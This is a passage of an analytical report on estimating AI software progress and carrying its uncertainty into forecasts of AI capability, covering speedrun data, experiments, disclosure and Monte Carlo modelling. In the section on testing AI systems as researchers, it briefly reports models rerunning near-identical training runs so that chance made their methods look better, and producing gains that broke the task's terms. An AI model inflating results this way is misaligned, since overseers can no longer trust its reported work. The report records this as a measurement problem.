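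The retrospective is an imperfect test. Nobody has yet built general AI, so Alexander can compare Cotra's date only with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. The 3.0× figure matches the scaling-law study's central estimate, which has a very wide interval. If Ho's best guess of 10× is closer to the truth, effective compute has grown about 36× a year and Cotra underestimated that growth by even more.

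Readers could change the assumptions in Cotra's model, but it still gave less than a 10% chance of general AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for quantities such as software progress.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose three kinds:

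- Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data, to find out how much progress comes from each.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software.
- Test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work well in large ones.

Researchers have since tried the first of these on small models, in the experiment described earlier that attributed most progress to data. Nobody appears to have published a test that gives teams random compute budgets. Such a test would separate the effects of labour and compute, which historical data cannot do. For example, if teams with ten times the compute made twice as much progress, a 1% increase in compute would produce about 0.3% more progress. The test would need many teams, because one team's lucky idea could skew the results of a small one.

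Ho and Whitfill note that only a few organisations could check whether an innovation works at the frontier, because the check requires enough compute for a frontier training run. In the February post, Ho calls for larger ablation experiments and for measurements of progress in post-training. Ho's impression is that Gundlach and colleagues used small models because they had little compute.

Experiments would not fix every fault in the model either. The standard equation does not limit how much research people can do in parallel, so it predicts that a large enough workforce would make unlimited progress almost at once. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

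### Contests with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids several faults in the data on commercial models. The contest fixes the hardware (eight H100 chips), the text and the target loss, so apart from random variation, only better software can shorten the training time. The code for each record is public, so researchers don't have to guess how the winner trained the model. They also don't have to convert a benchmark score into compute saved. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain.

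Analysts who use these records agree much more closely than those who study commercial models. For the period since 2019, Parker Whitfill's estimate and Hans Gundlach's, given earlier, are both between 1.6× and 1.7× a year. That difference would change r by about 13%, compared with the factor of 5.6 in the error budget.

But even with an accurate record of output, people can disagree about the rate of progress. A 31-fold gain over the contest's 22 months is 6.5× a year. The 1.6× estimate spreads about the same gain over seven years, because the contest began with a model like GPT-2.

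METR's classification of the records supports using the longer period, because much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, and adaptations of existing ideas contributed another factor of 3.0. Ideas that contestants invented contributed a factor of only 1.6, or about 1.3× a year.

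The research input is harder to measure, partly because the records include only ideas that worked. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain. It was also surprised to find that the effort behind each successful contribution seemed roughly unchanged since January 2025.

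The constant effort for each 1% gain is more likely due to contestants benefiting from research done elsewhere, which their own hours do not include, than to progress not getting harder. If progress were not getting harder, the exponent β would be zero and r would be infinite. A contest can fix the target and the hardware, but it cannot prevent contestants from benefiting from outside research.

AI agents can provide a more complete record of inputs, including failed attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by coding agents on a version of the contest that restricts changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The agents did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. They cut the number of training steps by 2%, from a human record of 2,990 to 2,930. In a later trial without internet access,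 Prime Intellect found that newer models still produced no fundamentally new method.

METR ran its own agents on the main speedrun, and experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. This gives some support to the view that counting researchers misses an important input. But METR thinks its set-up used compute inefficiently, so experiments may normally make up a smaller share of the cost.

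The speedrun leaves out much of AI software research. It excludes progress in data because its text is fixed, and its target excludes post-training. Its models are also far smaller than commercial ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports similar gains when contestants' methods train a model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 124 million, but that is still far from the frontier. Training times are now so short that the time spent starting the program and loading data could distort the results, so the post recommends measuring operations instead of time.

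### Testing AI systems as researchers

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could develop a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method that trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

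Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% when Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded gains that broke the terms of the task. Even with a known input and a fixed standard, the choice of scoring method changed the result by more than a factor of two.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make their methods look better. Similarly, in METR's speedrun tests, the apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their code. Automated research could therefore make records of software progress less reliable unless people check the results.

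The test shows how well AI can do research, which will affect future research input, but it does not estimate r. It covers one innovation, and Owen and Bye did not compare the models' costs with the human researchers' costs. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test. A series of results with costs for both humans and models would be more useful to forecasters than a single score.

Such tests have to keep up with the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

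### What companies could disclose

AI companies could reduce some of the errors without new research. Ho suspects that some researchers at these companies may already have good answers to a few of the open questions.

| Problem | What companies could disclose | What needs new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Compute for each stage of training, including synthetic data | Comparisons of old and new methods in large runs |
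| Method of estimating r | Internal estimates of efficiency for each year | Little, since the main need is a longer record |
| Growth of research input | Research staff, experiment compute and spending on data | Random compute budgets, to measure what each input contributes |
| Scale dependence | Results from models trained at several sizes | Older designs trained with much more compute |
| Transfer to general AI | Productivity gains on the companies' own work | Tests on tasks that developers have not optimised for |

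Full compute figures could change the estimates substantially. In the earlier example of rapidly growing post-training, counting all the training compute reduced software progress from 6× to 3.3× a year, which would lower r by a third. Companies also train small models to predict how large ones will perform. Publishing those results would show how capability rises with compute when the software stays the same, which the capability-index study had to estimate from only twelve models.

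Spending figures would reduce uncertainty about inputs. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at 59% to 75%, which leaves 25% to 41% for labour. Across that range, r changes by a factor of 1.6 in their calculation for a fixed stock of chips. A company could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing its research budget. Epoch AI already estimates that total spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, but these totals don't show how much of the compute goes to experiments.

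Disclosure would do less to reduce the error from scale dependence. Companies have no commercial reason to train an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP, so they are unlikely to have the results that would test Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. Someone would have to pay for those runs, or at least for enough intermediate runs to show whether the gap keeps widening.

Researchers cannot use disclosure or experiments to measure directly how well benchmark gains transfer to general AI, because nobody has trained such a system. They could get indirect evidence by measuring software progress on tasks that developers have not optimised for. If efficiency grew about half as fast on those tasks as on popular benchmarks, that would be some evidence for Davidson's factor of two.

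## How should the uncertainty be carried into forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters cannot wait for better measurements, so they have to use estimates of software progress that range from about 2× to 50× a year. Changing the estimate within this range hardly affects some forecasts but shifts others by years.

### When the error cancels

Suppose a forecaster knows how fast capability and training compute have grown, but not how fast software has improved. A simple model is

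growth of capability = k × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

where k is the gain in capability from a given proportional rise in effective compute. The forecaster assumes a rate of software progress, then chooses the k that reproduces past growth in capability. If the assumed rate is too high, the fitted k is too low by the same proportion, and the product is still right. As long as both trends continue, the forecast is the same whatever the assumed rate.

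For example, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, sets its model so that the Epoch Capabilities Index currently rises by 15 points a year. Suppose training compute grows 4× a year. If software improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 12×, and to match that rate the index must gain 6.0 points each time effective compute rises by a factor of e. If software improves 10× a year, effective compute grows 40×, and the gain must be 4.1 points. In both cases, the model forecasts a 15-point rise over the next year.

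The errors don't cancel if k and the software rate come from different sources. Combining the 6.0 points from the first case with the 10× from the second would give a forecast of 22 points a year, which is faster than the index has ever risen in this example.

Errors in the rate of software progress also don't cancel if the target is a fixed amount of effective compute. *Bio Anchors* used a fixed target, so when software improved faster than Cotra assumed, nothing in the model offset the error. The AI Futures Project instead estimates the effective compute a milestone requires by extrapolating trends in AI capability. If its rate of software progress is too high, it overestimates both the effective compute required and how fast effective compute grows, so the forecast date changes little.

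### When the mix of compute and software changes

The cancellation depends on compute and software continuing to grow in the same proportions. Suppose the continuous growth rate of training compute halves, so that compute grows 2× a year instead of 4×, while research effort grows as before. The table continues the example of an index that now rises by 15 points a year.

| Software progress per year | Source of the progress | Points per year if compute growth halves | Points per year if compute stops growing |
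|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Research | 10.8 (28% lower) | 6.6 |
| 10× | Research | 12.2 (19% lower) | 9.4 |
| 10× | Half research, half larger training runs | 9.8 (34% lower) | 4.7 |
| Any rate | Larger training runs only | 7.5 (50% lower) | 0 |

All four rows fit the past equally well. In this example, the source of software progress affects the forecast more than its rate does. If compute growth slows, going from 3× to 10× a year changes the forecast by 1.4 points, while attributing half of the 10× to larger training runs changes it by 2.4 points.

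Whitfill and colleagues published a forecast of this kind for METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. They assumed that software research depends only on the compute available for experiments, which grows in step with training compute. Over time, software efficiency then grows r times as fast as compute, which gives

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

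where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The forecast doesn't need separate values for ε and r. Dividing the past growth of the time horizon by the past growth of compute gives ε × (1 + r) directly. Their estimate that software improves 3.5× a year therefore plays no part in the main forecast, and its wide interval does no harm.

But their assumption implies that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability, as the last row of the table shows. It also rules out a runaway acceleration driven by software alone. When they added human researchers to the model in a rough calculation, the growth of capability fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

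They applied the formula to OpenAI, using its compute from 2018 to 2025 and its own spending projections to 2030. On these projections, compute keeps growing at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. AI would be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. Completing them 80% of the time would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

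Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve relating time horizon to compute. Within the model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, the time horizon seemed to rise more slowly at the highest levels of compute. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. This large change rests on a slight bend in 30 data points, and they consider the evidence for the bend weak.

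Long construction times could slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and that one of Meta's largest projects may take four to five. Spending has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

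The mix can also change within training. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested in late 2025 that progress had sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a low base. Kokotajlo expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning made up most of their training compute, because companies could not keep expanding it as quickly. A model fitted only to the fast years would not predict this slowdown.

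### Drawing the parameters together

Forecasters usually carry uncertainty through a model with a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a value for each parameter from a probability distribution, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The results are no more reliable than the distributions, and the distribution for software progress needs to be chosen with some care.

Growth multiples belong on a logarithmic scale. Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year has an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, with each end a factor of five from the middle. A normal distribution for the continuous growth rate, centred on 2.3, fits this well. But the average of the yearly multiples is about 22×, because a few very high draws pull it up. Running the model once with that average would forecast much faster progress than running it with Ho's best guess. Software would get worse in about 3% of draws, which a forecaster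 would probably want to exclude.

A bigger mistake is to draw r and the current rate of software progress independently, because this can produce implausible pairs even when each value is plausible by itself. Since r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by that of research input, each pair implies a growth rate for research input. For example, if software improves 10× a year and r is 0.5, research input must have grown 100× a year. If software improves 3× a year and r is 3, input must have grown only 1.4× a year, although staff at the leading companies grew 2× to 3×.

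To avoid such combinations, a forecaster can draw the historical quantities first and calculate the rest from them:

1. Draw growth rates for software efficiency and research input over the same years.
2. Draw the share of software growth that came from larger training runs. Divide the remaining growth by the growth of research input to get r.
3. Calculate k from the observed growth of capability, so that every run reproduces the past.
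4. Draw λ, which determines how much extra effort speeds up research, and set β to λ/r. The history says little about λ, but it affects how quickly any acceleration would happen.

The third row of the table above is one such draw, in which software improves 10× a year, half of that improvement comes from larger training runs, and research input grows 3× a year. These values give an r of about 1.05 and a k of 4.1.

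Step 2 should also allow for errors in the simple ratio, which gave nearly three times the result of the full statistical fit for Stockfish. The forecaster could draw a correction factor between, say, a third and 1.5. That range would be a judgement, but leaving out the factor means assuming the ratio is exact.

### The chance that r exceeds 1

Automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if r is above 1, so the forecaster needs to know how likely that is, and a median alone doesn't give that probability. The table uses a lognormal distribution for r, which means that the logarithm of r is normally distributed. The starting values are illustrative, though the median is the same as Davidson's final estimate.

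| Assumption | Median r | 90% interval | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.25 | 0.5–3.1 | 66% |
| Spread halved on the log scale | 1.25 | 0.8–2.0 | 79% |
| Median doubled | 2.5 | 1.0–6.2 | 95% |
| Median halved | 0.63 | 0.25–1.6 | 20% |

Moving the median changes the chance more than halving the spread does. Raising the estimate of software progress from 3× to 10× a year roughly doubles the median, and attributing half of the progress to compute halves it. Making both corrections would leave the chance at about 66%.

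Narrowing the range raises the chance only because the median is above 1. With a median of 0.8, halving the spread would lower the chance from 34% to 21%. Better data might also move the median, so a forecaster shouldn't expect more evidence to raise the 66% figure. If they did, their figure should already be higher.

New evidence does not always narrow a forecast. An author at the AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when AI will automate coding, and replied that on average it should, but that uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress is slow, the possible dates will spread over more years, partly because the group expects compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly later on.

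### Limits on parallel research

The calculation so far assumes the standard model, which puts no limit on parallel research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this assumption is implausible for the enormous numbers of AI researchers that automation could supply.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, make it and test it, probably several times. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results.

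In Trammell's model, the useful amount of research is limited by the effort available or by the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. Software that manages teams of AI agents is one such tool. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. Automation could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at first. After that, there are three possibilities:

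- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off a continuing acceleration.

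One way to add this to the earlier equation is to suppose that the ceiling rises by p% for each 1% gain in software efficiency. On a fixed stock of chips, the same gain raises research effort by 1%, so the ceiling eventually limits progress if p is below 1. In that case, progress accelerates only if p × r exceeds 1. With r at 2 and λ at 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 71% as long as the last when there is no ceiling, and 84% as long when p is 0.75. When p is 0.5, every doubling takes the same time.

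Past growth rates are still informative, because progress does not accelerate in Trammell's model either if r is below 1. But an r above 1 is no longer enough for progress to accelerate. If p is 0.75, r has to exceed 1.33. With the starting distribution above, the chance of that is 45%, compared with 66% for r exceeding 1.

Nobody has a good estimate of p. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so historical data may be of little use for estimating the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

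The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, and Trammell notes that automation could speed up research in other ways. AI systems might become better at choosing experiments, or developers might train them to approach problems in more varied ways than people do. A forecaster who thinks these effects will dominate should give the ceiling less weight.

### Weighting rival models

A forecaster can run several models and weight the results instead of choosing one. The weights below are invented, and the chances come from the starting distribution for r.

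| Model | Weight | Chance that progress accelerates on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 50% | 66% |
| Limit on parallel research, with p at 0.75 | 25% | 45% |
| Experiment compute is the only limit, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 25% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 44% |

Halving the spread of r would raise the weighted average from 44% to 50%. Doubling the weight on the last model, and reducing the other two weights in proportion, would lower it to 29%. The choice of weights can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the data on r. There is no formula for choosing the weights, but publishing them lets readers substitute their own.

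The forecaster should combine the three models' probabilities rather than average their parameters. Averaging the parameters would give a single model with a moderate limit on research, and its forecast would be one that none of the three predicts. It would also hide the disagreement between them, because a reader would see a forecast of moderate acceleration instead of two possibilities, acceleration or none.

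New evidence should change the weights given to different models as well as the parameters within each model. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a main model, under which an event has a 4% chance, and 10% to a rival, under which it has a 40% chance. If the event happens, the rival's weight should rise to 53%, which is (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04). A forecaster who adjusted only the main model's parameters would miss most of what the evidence implied.

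### How published models treat uncertainty

Davidson ran Monte Carlo simulations and published an interactive version of the model in which readers can change parameters such as r. But every run uses the same equations, in which software progress depends only on research input and a given innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, shares the second assumption. According to its documentation, the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and does not capture differences between small and large training runs. The model also leaves out the supply and quality of data. Users can change the returns to research and many other parameters.

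GATE has an optional uncertainty module, which models investors who don't know how much compute AI will need to automate a given share of work and who learn from results as they go. Their uncertainty can lead them to invest less, which slows automation within the model. A forecaster who turns the module on still gets a scenario for one set of assumptions, and has to vary the returns to software research separately.

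The AI Futures Project goes further in combining simulations with judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes a Monte Carlo model in which some parameters are correlated. In runs where AI improves quickly at coding, for example, it also tends to improve quickly at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The group says that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

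In 38% of the model's runs, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling of research speed faster than the last after AI had automated all the research. This condition is close to the threshold of r = 1. In the median run, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so a reader who saw only the median would conclude that progress slows and miss the 38% chance that it speeds up.

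The authors then adjust the model's results by hand. In December 2025, the model's median date for an automated coder, using Eli Lifland's parameters, was late 2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages.

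By April the forecasts had moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because both now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. This revision changed the estimated output of AI research, and it affected the forecasts because the model extrapolates the time-horizon trend.

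In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and the other the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author weighted the three methods, giving the most weight to engineers' productivity. The table gives their final forecasts for an automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

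| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by about two years, but the 90th percentiles differ by 40. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he cut its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

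Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. But the methods are less independent than they look, because Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

### A test of the AI Futures model

The next update came only three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

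In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They kept the model and its parameter distributions, but used only the runs that matched the new figure. In the median run, a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, arrived in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered median moved later when they also required the runs to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this ruled out many runs in which the speedup grew very quickly.

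Filtering is a form of the joint sampling described above, since it removes combinations of parameters that conflict with the evidence. Here, however, it treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Depending on the choices METR made in its analysis, scores grew at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the growth rate in each case, the speedup from AI was between 1.1 and 2.5 times. When METR included models from all developers, scores grew at 1.4 times the earlier rate, which would imply a speedup from AI of about 1.3 times.

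A forecaster could instead keep every run and give more weight to those that make METR's result more likely. Runs with a speedup of 1.4 would still count, but less than runs with a speedup of 1.7. This would probably produce a later and wider forecast than filtering at 1.7, because the original distribution had far more runs at the lower speedups.

Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The uncertainty about software output that affected Davidson's forecast therefore remains, even though the measurements now come from inside a leading company.

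### Can wide ranges hide a wrong model?

Critics often object that Monte Carlo forecasts make a model look more reliable than it is. If the equations are wrong, every run contains the same error, whatever the parameters, yet the wide interval gives the impression that the forecaster has allowed for it.

In Davidson's model, assuming that the hardest tasks need more compute can lower the compute needed for easy tasks. The model calculates the compute needed to automate easy tasks from two parameters: the compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of them. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson assumed, but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged. The compute needed to automate 5% of tasks then falls about 12-fold, and investors in the model recognise AI's potential roughly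 two and a half years earlier. Drawing both parameters from wide distributions would not remove this link, because it is built into the equations.

The AI Futures Project found a similar fault in the model behind *AI 2027*, which did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Correcting this, along with an overestimate of how much early AI systems would help, moved the forecast for automated coding about two years later. Including experiment compute added about another year. The group says that such improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

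One reply is that forecasts made without an explicit model have the same faults, but nobody can find them. Others could find the problem with Davidson's automation curve because the code was public. A model also shows which belief has to change when a prediction fails. These are good reasons to publish models, but they don't justify trusting the models' intervals.

The AI Futures Project handles this uncertainty by adjusting its model's output for unknown errors, as Lifland and Halstead did. But it is hard to know which way to adjust it. Lifland had pushed back the dates in previous forecasts for this reason, and thought the decision had proved right. In November 2026, however, AI seemed to be speeding up research more than the model had predicted. Unless there is a specific reason to expect an error in one direction, widening the forecast on both sides is safer than moving the median.

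Using several different kinds of model gives better protection. In November, Lifland and colleagues compared their filtered model with several simple extrapolations. The results differed by up to about a year and a half, which shows some of the uncertainty that using a single model would hide. But most of these methods relied on the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence could shift their results in the same direction.

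Forecasters can also test a model on data they did not use to fit it, for example by fitting it to the years up to 2023 and checking how often later results fall inside its 90% intervals. If the model fails this test, it needs different equations or wider distributions. Even if it passes, it could still fail when compute growth slows or AI takes over most of the research, because the test years contain little evidence about either.
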